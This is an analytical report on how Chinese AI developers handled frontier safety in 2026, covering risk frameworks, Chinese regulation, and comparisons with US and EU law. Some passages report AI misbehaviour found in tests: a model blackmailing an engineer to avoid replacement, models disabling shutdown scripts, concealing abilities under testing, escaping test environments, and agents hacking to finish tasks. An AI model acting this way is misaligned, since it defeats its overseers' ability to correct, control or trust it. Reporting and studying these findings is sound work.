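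Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since customers then have to buy access from it. Its record doesn't suggest a settled safety policy. It kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then decided to publish the weights of the larger Qwen 3.8 Max in July. Willison relays a theory from the technology analyst Ben Thompson that Alibaba changed course because Xi Jinping had just called for more open source.

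ByteDance created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August, on the same level as the teams that build its models and run Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists the department's known duties, which are narrower than its name suggests. They are finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and checking quality. The department grew out of a data team, and its head used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. ByteDance could use the department's control over training data to remove hacking material, as Moonshot did, but none of the listed duties refers to severe harm.

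The May review found no safety results for Baidu's Ernie 5.1 or MiniMax 2.7. Thorbecke credits some companies with taking safety more seriously in the autumn, but does not include Baidu, MiniMax or StepFun among them.

### When should a developer stop?

None of these companies has shown that it decided in advance which test result would make it hold a model back. Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed institute, has written a procedure for making that decision. The procedure starts from a principle the laboratory calls the AI-45° Law. Under it, a developer should improve safety as fast as capability, which would trace a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

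This "law" is advice. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on the scale chosen for each axis. Testers can apply the principle only by replacing the graph with specific limits for specific harms, as the laboratory did in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

The testers begin with a scenario: where the model will run, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities that would take. For a cyberattack, this might be an amateur criminal using an agent with internet access, who would need the agent to build a working exploit. They then set two limits. The yellow line is an early warning that the model has some of the abilities the scenario requires, and the red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. After testing, a model falls into one of three zones:

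- **Green:** the developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer has to strengthen the safeguards and restrict access.
- **Red:** the developer has to suspend deployment, development or both.

A more capable model has to be tested again, even if the previous version got a green result. In the report's first edition, from July 2025, the researchers found no model in the red zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, but none had crossed the yellow line for hacking. Given what Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do a year later, models of their strength would probably cross it.

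Zhipu restricted access to GLM-5.3 and added extra monitoring for the first two weeks, much like the yellow zone in the laboratory's framework. A developer can't restrict access to a model after publishing its weights, so an open-weight developer can't safely publish a model that needs controlled access and has to treat the yellow line as a red line for publication. Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent have tried to avoid this limit by making the model itself safer. The laboratory can't force them to accept it because its framework doesn't bind any company.

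### A Chinese system card beside an American one

Tencent's card for Hy4 came out 18 months after Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4. Models were much weaker when Anthropic published its card, so Tencent has the advantage of hindsight in a comparison of the two.

| Item | Tencent, Hy4 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2026 | May 2025 |
| Length | 81 pages | About 120 pages |
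| Planned publication | In the days after launch | On launch day |
| Outside testers | Alice and Fangcun AI | Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes |
| Main severe risks | Cyberattacks and biological harm | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and dangerous autonomy |
| Main precaution | Cyber training data limited to defensive content | Extra filters against weapons misuse and tighter security for the weights |
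| Weights | Open | Closed |

The two are closest on outside testing, where Tencent did roughly what Anthropic had done. But Anthropic's testers included two governments, which have classified knowledge about weapons that private firms usually lack. This difference matters more for biological and nuclear risks than for hacking, where private testers are often just as good.

The bigger difference is in how test results affect a model's release. Anthropic had a written policy that required certain protections for models with certain abilities. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections. Tencent's main precaution came earlier, in the choice of training data. That is sensible for an open-weight model because it is one of the few safeguards that users can't simply switch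 off. But it doesn't commit Tencent to holding back the next model if the tests go badly.

Anthropic also published unfavorable results about its own model. In one invented scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that engineers were about to replace it and that one of them was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail that engineer in 84 percent of runs. Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version because of how often it schemed and deceived. Among the Chinese documents of autumn 2026, the nearest equivalent is the 40 percent shutdown figure for V4 Pro, which Concordia published after DeepSeek agreed not to block its publication.

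## What do Chinese rules require of AI developers?

China's binding rules on AI are detailed and mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users. The government checks a chatbot against them before the public can use it. Severe harm comes up mainly in guidance documents, which carry no penalties. No Chinese rule required DeepSeek to pay Concordia or Tencent to hire outside testers.

### Launching a chatbot

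The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. Seven government bodies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator that also runs online censorship. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They explicitly exempt organizations that develop or use such models without offering them to the public there, so a developer could train a very powerful model, use it only for its own research, and file nothing under these measures.

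Before launching a chatbot, a company must assess it against the content-security standard, with its 31 risks and bank of 2,000 questions. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under CAC's guidance, wrote the standard. The 2024 version, which became a national standard in 2025, starts with the training data. The company must sample each source before collecting from it and reject the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is illegal or harmful. Staff must later read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, and 96 percent have to pass.

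The company then tests the model's answers. It draws at least 1,000 questions from the main bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. A second bank holds questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of 300. A third bank holds questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. This third test stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether.

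The company sends its results to CAC's provincial office, along with the test questions, the list of blocked keywords and the instructions it gave the people who labeled its data. Officials there test the model themselves and pass the file to CAC in Beijing, which adds approved services to a public list. The list had 302 services at the end of 2024. An app that only calls a model already on the list needs a simpler local registration. Under separate rules from 2022, the company must also register its algorithm with CAC within ten working days of launch.

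For most companies, the main consequence of failing is delay. In 2024 an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons, and that the process took months. After launch, CAC can issue a warning, order changes or suspend the service. The maximum fine for breaking the algorithm rules is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), which is trivial for any of the nine leading developers. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for the worst failures to stop banned content. Even a fine of that size matters less to a company like ByteDance than having its chatbot suspended.

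The TC260 standard is formally voluntary, but it became compulsory in practice because CAC checks filings against it. CAC could do the same with other TC260 documents.

### Labels, companions and agents

Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. They must put a visible or audible label on material that might mislead people, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated. CAC shares enforcement with the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

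The 2023 measures required companies to keep minors from becoming dependent on generative AI. Rules on AI companions go further, and took effect in mid-July 2026, according to the Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). CAC's December 2025 draft would have required companies to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. Minors would have needed a guardian's consent to use an AI for emotional companionship. A service with a million registered users, or 100,000 active in a month, would have needed a security assessment.

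These are clearly safety rules, and they address a harm that has already killed people in other countries. They also show that Chinese regulators can act quickly, since the companion rules took effect about seven months after the public draft.

For agents, the same digest records a voluntary industry pact from that week on protecting personal data. An agent offered to the public must still meet the 2023 measures if it generates content. But those measures were written for systems that answer questions, and an agent can do damage without producing any banned text, for example by deleting a company's files.

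### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260 has addressed loss of control more directly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has published every September since 2024. The framework lists risks and suggests countermeasures for developers, service providers and users.

Version 1.0 came out on September 9, 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces its official English text. The framework listed loss of control last among the ethical risks, describing a future in which an AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. The committee also warned that AI could help people misuse knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

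TC260 released version 2.0 of its framework on September 15, 2025, according to Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. The new version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw it as a sign of growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They treat the framework as a guide to what Chinese technical experts and policy advisers think, and it is a better guide to that than to what companies do.

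Version 3.0 followed on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control partly as something that is already happening. It cites models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that hid their abilities once they detected a test, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. Over the next two months, Fangcun AI and Concordia measured the disabling of shutdown scripts in DeepSeek's models.

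The preface to 3.0 warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control how it develops. The committee gives agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot) their own risk categories, and adds an appendix on managing agents. The committee also describes how an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack a computer system to help it finish the task.

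TC260 also acknowledges that open-weight models have weak safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy once a flaw is found. It criticizes closed models too, because outsiders can't easily audit safeguards that one company designs in private. According to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a repost of a state television interview, version 3.0 lists prohibited conduct for people who download and use open models.

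Version 3.0 of the framework is voluntary. A standards committee can't create offenses or fines, so the conduct it lists as "prohibited" carries no penalty unless another law already bans it. Wen Yuheng, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls the framework a benchmark that regulators may use when they supervise companies. The content standard gained its force that way, but it contains numbers that officials can check. The opening principles of 3.0 make innovation the "first priority", and on catastrophic risk they include only a promise to study guidelines that everyone could agree on.

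Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains the yearly updates as a way for CAC to stay influential in AI policy while other bodies take on more of it. This may well be true, but the committee's technical worries could still be sincere.

### Can a developer comply without testing for severe harm?

SemiAnalysis claims that a Chinese lab can meet every rule without running a dangerous-capability evaluation. This is true of the binding rules on launching a chatbot, which require data checks, question banks, filings and labels, but no such evaluation.

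The question banks come closest to testing for severe harm. Their risk list includes terrorism and threats to national security, so a company might well ask its model how to build a bomb. But the pass mark suits censorship better than weapons, because a model can answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. That many bad answers about history would embarrass the company, but even one useful answer about a pathogen could be a disaster. Testing only with questions can also miss dangerous behavior, since a model can refuse malicious questions and still carry out the attack when given it as a task, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's tests.

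China's rules on research ethics, in force since December 2023, are a partial exception. They require outside experts to review certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for uses that could threaten safety or health. The experts could ask for a capability test, but the rules don't require one, and a general-purpose chatbot may not fall into that category.

Officials may also run tests that they don't publish. CAC's staff try out each model before approving it, and they could ask it to write an exploit. But Wang Zhiwei, of CAC's data and technology support center, said in CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and weak guardrails. The first two are mostly ordinary security problems, but testing guardrails would cover part of frontier safety.

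State testing outside the filing process has also been inconsistent in its focus on severe harm. In the first round of its safety benchmark, in 2024, CAICT tested models for traits such as a desire for power and hostility to humanity. The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report*. CAICT tested for misuse again that November, this time in coding models. Participation in all of these tests was voluntary.

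SemiAnalysis's claim would be too strong if "every rule" included promises. A company that signed the Seoul commitments or the *anquan* pledge and never tested for severe harm would be breaking a promise, though not the law.

### The law that keeps being postponed

China has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then replaced it in the 2025 plan with a vaguer promise to legislate for AI's "healthy development". AI Safety in China reports that by late 2025 lawmakers were still considering a comprehensive law but did not treat it as urgent.

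The idea of a comprehensive AI law returned in 2026. On May 11, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation, while the standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, listed AI among the subjects it might consider once a draft was ready (Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法* (2026)). On July 31, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on an AI law, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026). It repeated the promise on November 3 and added safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026).

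Three days later the standing committee ended its session. It had passed laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctica and ratified the treaty setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, but the list of new laws in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) includes no AI law.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about how soon China should pass a general AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, told Legal Daily that China should keep making small rules for specific problems and write the general law once it better understands the technology and its uses. He also wants the filing and assessment system, which now rests on ministry-level rules, moved into a higher-ranking law. His colleague Zhou Hui thinks waiting is dangerous. In an essay that AI Safety in China summarizes, Zhou rejects developing first and regulating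 later, and proposes that the State Council be able to suspend the development or deployment of an extremely dangerous AI system. He admits that lawyers in China have reached no consensus on whether the country needs a comprehensive law now.

Zhi's approach has worked well for deepfakes and AI companions, where regulators could watch a problem appear and then write a rule for it. It works poorly for catastrophic risks, because the first clear case might be the catastrophe. Zhou's proposal would also need a way for the government to learn that a model is dangerous before it is released, which China's binding rules don't yet provide.

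Adoption has firmer targets than safety. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. The plan sets adoption targets for smart devices, agents and similar applications of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. It also calls for systems to monitor AI risks, warn of them early and respond to emergencies, but sets no comparable number or date for any of these. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) describes the plan as a flywheel in which innovation and use drive each other, and argues that it can last only with safety built into it. An official would find it much easier to see that adoption was below 70 percent than to see that nobody had tested a model for biological risks.

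The government does write binding rules about powerful technology when it worries about losing an advantage. *Beijing's Turn* (Token Runner, 2026) reports that on October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. These controls would affect who gets the technology, but a company could comply without testing its model for severe harm.

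### California, Europe and Washington

California and the European Union have laws aimed at severe harm from the most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

| | China's generative AI rules | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable models |
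|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public services in mainland China | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers of models presumed to pose "systemic risk", normally above 10^25 operations |
| Testing for severe harm | Not required | The developer must publish its method and follow it | Required, including adversarial tests |
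| What the public sees | A list of approved services | Safety framework and a report with each new frontier model | Little; most documents go to regulators |
| Incidents to report | Illegal content and cybersecurity incidents | Critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Serious incidents |
| Main enforcer | CAC | State attorney general | European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | 10 million yuan for the worst content failures | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

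China requires developers to get the regulator's approval before they open a chatbot to the public, which neither California nor the EU does. California lets each developer choose its own tests and limits, so a company could publish a weak method and follow it, but outsiders could at least read and criticize the method. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which China's 2023 measures don't cover.

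The European law requires any developer that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU to evaluate it, even if the developer is based in China and publishes the weights. Moonshot or DeepSeek could therefore have to run an evaluation for European regulators that China's rules on chatbots don't require. Enforcement is new, though, and it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no European office or staff.

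US federal law requires very little of AI developers, and no federal statute makes them test frontier models for dangerous capabilities or publish the results. In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, which Congress would have to turn into law. *The White House Releases A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Lin, 2026) quotes David Sacks, reportedly the administration's lead on AI policy at the time, presenting the framework as an answer to a "patchwork" of state rules. A federal law along those lines could override California's SB 53, and its effect on how much American developers test would depend on what replaced the state's requirements.

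Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 before the Californian or European duties applied, so the lack of a legal requirement in China can't by itself explain why Chinese developers had published so little by then.

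## Why have Chinese developers put engineering first?

Six explanations are common. Chinese developers were behind the Americans, they lacked chips, and they were short of time and money. They spent their compliance effort on censorship, their founders and engineers mainly wanted to build things, and they gave their models away. All of these are at least partly true, but a company can be short of chips and publish few safety tests without one causing the other. Being behind explains the most, followed by a shortage of people whose job or mission was to worry about severe harm.

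Comparing companies helps separate the causes. Zhipu took up frontier safety earlier than other Chinese startups working under the same conditions. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have had money and chips that the startups lacked. Meta and xAI are American and don't have to satisfy Chinese censors, yet their safety grades in December 2025 were in the same range as those of Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

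| If this were the main cause | We should find that |
|---|---|
| Weaker models | Developers in any country start safety work when their own models become dangerous |
| Scarce chips | Developers with more chips do more safety work |
| Price wars and hurry | Richer and less hurried companies do more |
| Political content rules | Developers outside those rules do more |
| Engineering culture | Chinese companies behave alike and change slowly |
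| Open weights | Developers that keep their models closed do more |

### Are the models too weak to worry about?

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, gave the best-known version of this argument on September 17, 2026, days after Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. Xu told reporters in Shanghai that American developers have so much computing power that perhaps only they know how advanced their models are. They might therefore see risks that Chinese developers cannot, he said, and the Chinese may need to "speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, according to Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet to see frontier* (2026). In the full exchange, which Huawei published in October and IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) covered, Xu added that Chinese developers might come to share the Americans' feelings once they caught up.

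Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of AI computing equipment, so Xu has a commercial interest in faster development. But people with less to gain agree with his premise. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks staff at American labs may see more dangerous things because progress there is faster. For *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* ("China has no time for AI panic"), Lin (2026) interviewed Chinese engineers and safety specialists that month. They knew about the existential risks but saw loss of control as an American problem for now, and were much more concerned with catching up.

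Zhipu and Moonshot took their main precautions only after their models had become good at hacking, which fits this explanation well.

The explanation is weaker when we compare models of similar ability. CAISI's tests in April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with the best American models of August 2025. V4 was probably better than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May 2025 along with its tests for severe harm. DeepSeek released V4 without any such tests. V4 was therefore strong enough to be worth testing, at least by the standard Anthropic had applied a year earlier.

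Developers that trail the leaders can argue that others have already tested the risks of models like theirs. Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, heard something like this about the startups. In Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, he compares them to Meta when it published the weights of its Llama models and was about a year behind the leaders. As he understood it, Meta reasoned that if models of that ability were going to cause a disaster, the leaders' models would already have caused one. Labenz thinks Meta has been right so far.

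However, the leaders' models were closed, so a year without accidents from one of them is only modest evidence that an equally capable model would be safe if nobody monitored its use. The Chinese developers also trail the leaders by less time than Meta did, so they have less time to learn from other companies' accidents.

Xu's account was also becoming outdated as he gave it. Lin mentions a series of cybersecurity breaches in the previous two months involving agents from leading labs in both countries. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports that a Chinese developer who trained agents said in the spring that the main difficulty was stopping the agent from hacking websites. Its author also tested Tencent's WeChat version of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and saw it try to get past China's internet censorship to find information.

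xAI is a further problem for this explanation. Its Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis ranking when it came out in July 2025, but xAI released it without a system card and published one only the following month. A developer can reach the frontier and still be slow to report on safety.

### Too few chips

American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, and in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* he describes them as desperate for more of these chips. A World Economic Forum (2025) article argues that the controls strengthened the incentive to get more out of each watt, dollar and chip.

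DeepSeek V4 Pro shows what engineers can do under that pressure. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its network is divided into many parts called experts, and a small component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to White, in *Eight Days in China*. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

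6 × 49 billion × 32 trillion ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

If the model used every parameter for every token, the same calculation would give about 3.1 × 10^26 operations, or 33 times as many. Despite this saving, all 1.6 trillion parameters still have to fit in memory, and the engineers have to keep the router from overusing a few experts. The saving also puts the estimate just below the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk, although later training could take V4 Pro above that threshold.

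Scarce chips clearly explain why DeepSeek's engineers work so hard on efficiency, but not the lack of safety results, because much safety work needs few chips. DeepSeek's technical report for V3, its model of December 2024, puts the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, or 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Post-training, the stage in which developers usually teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, took about 5,000 of those hours, or less than 0.2 percent. DeepSeek could have doubled that stage for about $10,000 more in chip time. Developers now spend far more on post-training, mostly to make their models better at reasoning and long tasks. Tests are also fairly cheap. Fangcun AI tested a later DeepSeek model without funding from DeepSeek.

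Some safety work uses a lot of computing power. Running a filter on every request leaves a developer with fewer chips to serve customers, and serious interpretability research also needs chips. A chip shortage could therefore weaken the protections on a developer's own service.

Technicians at Moonshot told China Chatbot that AI safety research was "overrated" and that, given the company's limited computing power, they had little need to study the dangers of superintelligence. They seem to have meant that they couldn't build anything that dangerous, which is Xu's argument. Their comment doesn't mean that Moonshot lacked the chips to test its existing models.

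Companies with more chips haven't published more safety results, either. According to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and more to the bigger internet companies. Yet by SemiAnalysis's rough count, the large companies published safety results for a smaller share of their releases than the startups did. Meta and xAI have far more computing power than any Chinese startup, but their safety grades were no better.

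### Price wars and release dates

DeepSeek set off a price war among Chinese developers in 2024. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses it in a July 2024 interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. When prices fall, companies look for spending they can cut without customers noticing, and dangerous-capability evaluations are an obvious candidate.

Chinese developers also release models at a demanding pace. White counted new open models from Moonshot, Alibaba, Xiaomi, InclusionAI and DeepSeek in one week of April 2026. He found that the teams were small and that their researchers were about 25 on average. China Chatbot describes strong commercial pressure to get agents to market, with companies trying to do as much as they could before the government stepped in.

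DeepSeek is the best counterexample. According to the leaked minutes from July 2026, Liang told investors that required work takes no more than half of his employees' time. He said they spend the rest on their own projects, if computing power is available, and rarely work overtime. He had reasons to make the company sound attractive, but if his account is even roughly true, DeepSeek's researchers had time for safety testing. The company still released V4 in April without any safety results.

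If money is the main problem, large companies should do more safety work than startups, and Labenz did get the impression that they were more inclined to do it. He suggests that they have more to lose, can more easily afford it, and have had longer to develop careful habits. SemiAnalysis's percentages suggest the opposite, but they cover only published results. Executives at one large company insisted to Labenz that they cared about catastrophic risks, and said they had an AI agent write a daily report on the American safety debate.

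Labenz also cites a July 2026 review by Concordia AI, which found that five of ten major Chinese companies had recently published a safety evaluation alongside a model. Inferential Gap's review in May, which covered only the latest launch documents, had found none. Some developers had evidently done this work for one model and skipped it for the next. Hurry could explain this, since a company that has already built a test can run it again for little money but may not want to wait for the results.

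### Political content comes first

A Chinese company can lose its permit if its chatbot gives the wrong answer about politics. In 2023, officials even stopped Chinese companies from launching chatbots for roughly six months while writing the standards, according to Cognitive Revolution. The binding rules on launching a chatbot don't require any test for severe harm, so a sensible manager would deal with politics first.

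Accounts differ on how much attention the regulator now demands from companies. Labenz heard that they deal with it weekly and sometimes daily. China Chatbot reported, based on a conversation, that the regulator was taking a fairly hands-off approach. Both accounts are anecdotal and may describe different companies.

If political work had crowded out frontier safety, the companies that did the least political work should have done more to prevent severe harm. In China Chatbot's tests, Zhipu's and Moonshot's models discussed subjects such as human rights in China more readily, while Alibaba's and DeepSeek's gave answers closer to the party's line. Zhipu later became the first company in China to stage a release for safety reasons, but Moonshot published Kimi K3 with weak safeguards. By that summer, the companies Labenz met seemed to think they had worked out content security, and they talked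 constantly about how to control agents.

Having foreign customers doesn't seem to have changed developers' priorities much either. MiniMax relies heavily on markets abroad, but Inferential Gap found no safety results for the company's 2.7 model.

A better version of this explanation is that companies and officials could each assume frontier safety was the other's responsibility. Labenz's best guess about why companies didn't keep their promises from Seoul is that both officials and companies regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might be overstepping. The government had not fully taken up that job. China has an AI safety body, CnAISDA, as a counterpart to the British and American institutes, but in 2025 it was mainly for international engagement. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that it was not yet set up to do significant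 research or testing of its own.

Nobody seems to have forbidden companies from publishing. Concordia runs a public website in Chinese and English that scores 47 models from both countries on capability and safety, and the Chinese models do poorly. Tencent later published its system card for Hy4. Companies may have found it safer to wait until another Chinese organization had gone first.

### Engineering culture

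To explain the missing safety tests by an "engineering culture", we need separate evidence of what founders and researchers care about. If the missing tests are the only evidence of that culture, the explanation is circular.

Liang has been consistent about his aims. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reports that he wanted to build human-level AI when he set up DeepSeek in May 2023. A year later, he described his goal as "advancing the technological frontier" rather than making quick profits (Fortune, 2025). In the leaked minutes of 2026, he put AGI ahead of any product and expected self-improving AI to solve robotics later. ChinaTalk points out that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

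A founder raising money has little reason to bring up existential risk from AI, and Liang's investors mostly asked about training on Chinese chips. But he was describing recursive self-improvement, and he seems to have treated it as simply useful.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 interview, Concordia AI founder Brian Tse describes Chinese entrepreneurs in general as much less interested than Americans in when AGI will arrive. He says they care more about self-sufficiency, practical applications and profit. Liang doesn't fit this description well, and by late 2026 others didn't either. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

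The best evidence about ordinary researchers comes from people who visited the labs. Lambert found that far fewer researchers there than in America had developed opinions on the long-term risks of AI or wanted to influence such things. "Their role is to build the best model," he wrote. He first attributed this to humility, but later revised his explanation to include an upbringing that doesn't encourage debate about how society should change. A reader who claimed to work at one of the labs replied that broader thinking there is often overridden by "a pure engineering mindset and also by power".

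Visitors meet only a few people at each company, and those people want to make a good impression. White, who was on the same trip, reports that most major labs have safety researchers, who work mainly on content, compliance and misuse. He heard little of the talk about extinction that is common at Anthropic or OpenAI. But these researchers have heard the arguments. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that Chinese researchers, especially younger ones, follow the debate on X and other foreign platforms.

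The evidence about institutions is firmer. In the United States, AI safety began at the fringe, with non-profits that needed to persuade only one or two rich donors. Chinese non-profits need more government approval, and most provide conventional social services. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, an older forum post, describes Chinese AI safety forums used mostly by expatriates and people outside the country.

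Chinese universities have since taken up much of the safety research. By 2025, Concordia had counted about 31 Chinese groups that had published several safety papers. Its database was growing by a couple of papers a month in 2023 and by 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The shortage of safety researchers was therefore worst when the leading startups were choosing their first staff and priorities, and it has eased since.

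Labenz argues that without OpenAI and Anthropic, much of the reported difference between the United States and China would disappear, and the remaining American companies would have only a slim lead. People who took catastrophic risk seriously helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic. Most technology companies in either country build first and look for rare disasters later, so we may not need a special Chinese culture to explain why DeepSeek did the same.

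Zhipu's history also counts against a purely national explanation. Both Zhipu and Moonshot came out of Tsinghua University and hire from the same pool of engineers. But Zhipu had a co-founder, Tang Jie, who had shown an interest in frontier safety, and it signed the Seoul commitments. A founder's interests seem to matter, though they weren't enough to make Zhipu keep those commitments on time.

### Open weights

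Chinese developers have several good reasons to give models away. One Moonshot researcher told China Chatbot that without open source, "no-one knows who we are". Interconnects explains that outside programmers find faults and suggest improvements, while the company can keep a specially trained version for its own products. According to UTS (2025), Liang has argued that a closed model gives only a short-lived advantage and that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing its code and papers.

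DeepSeek gives away its model's weights but also sells access to the same model. Businesses can run it on their own machines without paying the company, but many would rather pay DeepSeek to run it for them. Liang told investors that business customers were his largest source of revenue, which he expected to reach hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026.

Some developers also argue that open weights improve security because defenders can inspect a model and adapt it to their needs (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). This does help defenders, but attackers can adapt the model too.

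Releasing open weights also gives developers less reason to build safeguards. Users can strip out refusals and run the model without filters, so a manager could reasonably decide to assign staff to other work.

Labenz heard a Chinese defense of open weights that American critics tend to skip. China regulates services, and people there expect businesses to run the big models under government supervision. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so a disturbed person can't run it on a laptop. This is a fair point about lone amateurs, but it does little to address criminal groups that can rent servers or the misuse of smaller models.

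Whether a release can be reversed also depends on the user's country. Labenz thinks Chinese officials could make cloud companies stop offering a dangerous model and could find an unregistered server by its electricity use. Few other governments could do that, so a release that Beijing might partly reverse at home would be permanent almost everywhere else. In 2026, media outlets reported that China might restrict access to its open models, but according to DigiChina's *Forum*, it was unclear whether the motive was safety or control of technology.

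Open weights are probably not the main reason for the lack of testing, because closed developers would then have tested more. ByteDance, which Lambert describes as the only closed frontier lab in China, included no safety results in the "model card" for its Seed 2.0. OpenAI, by contrast, tested its open-weight gpt-oss models before it published them in August 2025. It trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see how capable an attacker could make it. An open-weight developer has more reason to run such a test than a closed one, because it can't withdraw the model afterwards.

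Open weights influenced which precautions Chinese companies chose once they had decided to act. Limiting training data and delaying publication make more sense for an open model than adding more refusals.

### Why did five companies change in one autumn?

Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Alibaba all took practical safety steps between August and November 2026. Their engineers' culture had not changed in those four months. The companies were still publishing weights, the content rules still applied, and chips were still scarce. Xu said in September that Huawei couldn't make enough AI equipment to meet Chinese demand. These conditions may have held safety work back for years, but they can't explain why it picked up in those months.

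The models had become much better at hacking, though, and several companies had a lot more money. Foreign governments had published embarrassing test results, and the American argument about AI risk had become front-page news. Because all this happened within a few months, we can't tell from the dates alone which change mattered most.

StepFun and MiniMax had also raised money that year, but neither took a comparable public step that autumn. The three startups that did, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu, had the strongest Chinese models in the October rankings, so capability fits the pattern better than money does. The companies' own explanations are consistent with this, since Zhipu, Moonshot and Tencent all referred to hacking. ByteDance is an exception, because it had strong models and plenty of money but took no comparable step.

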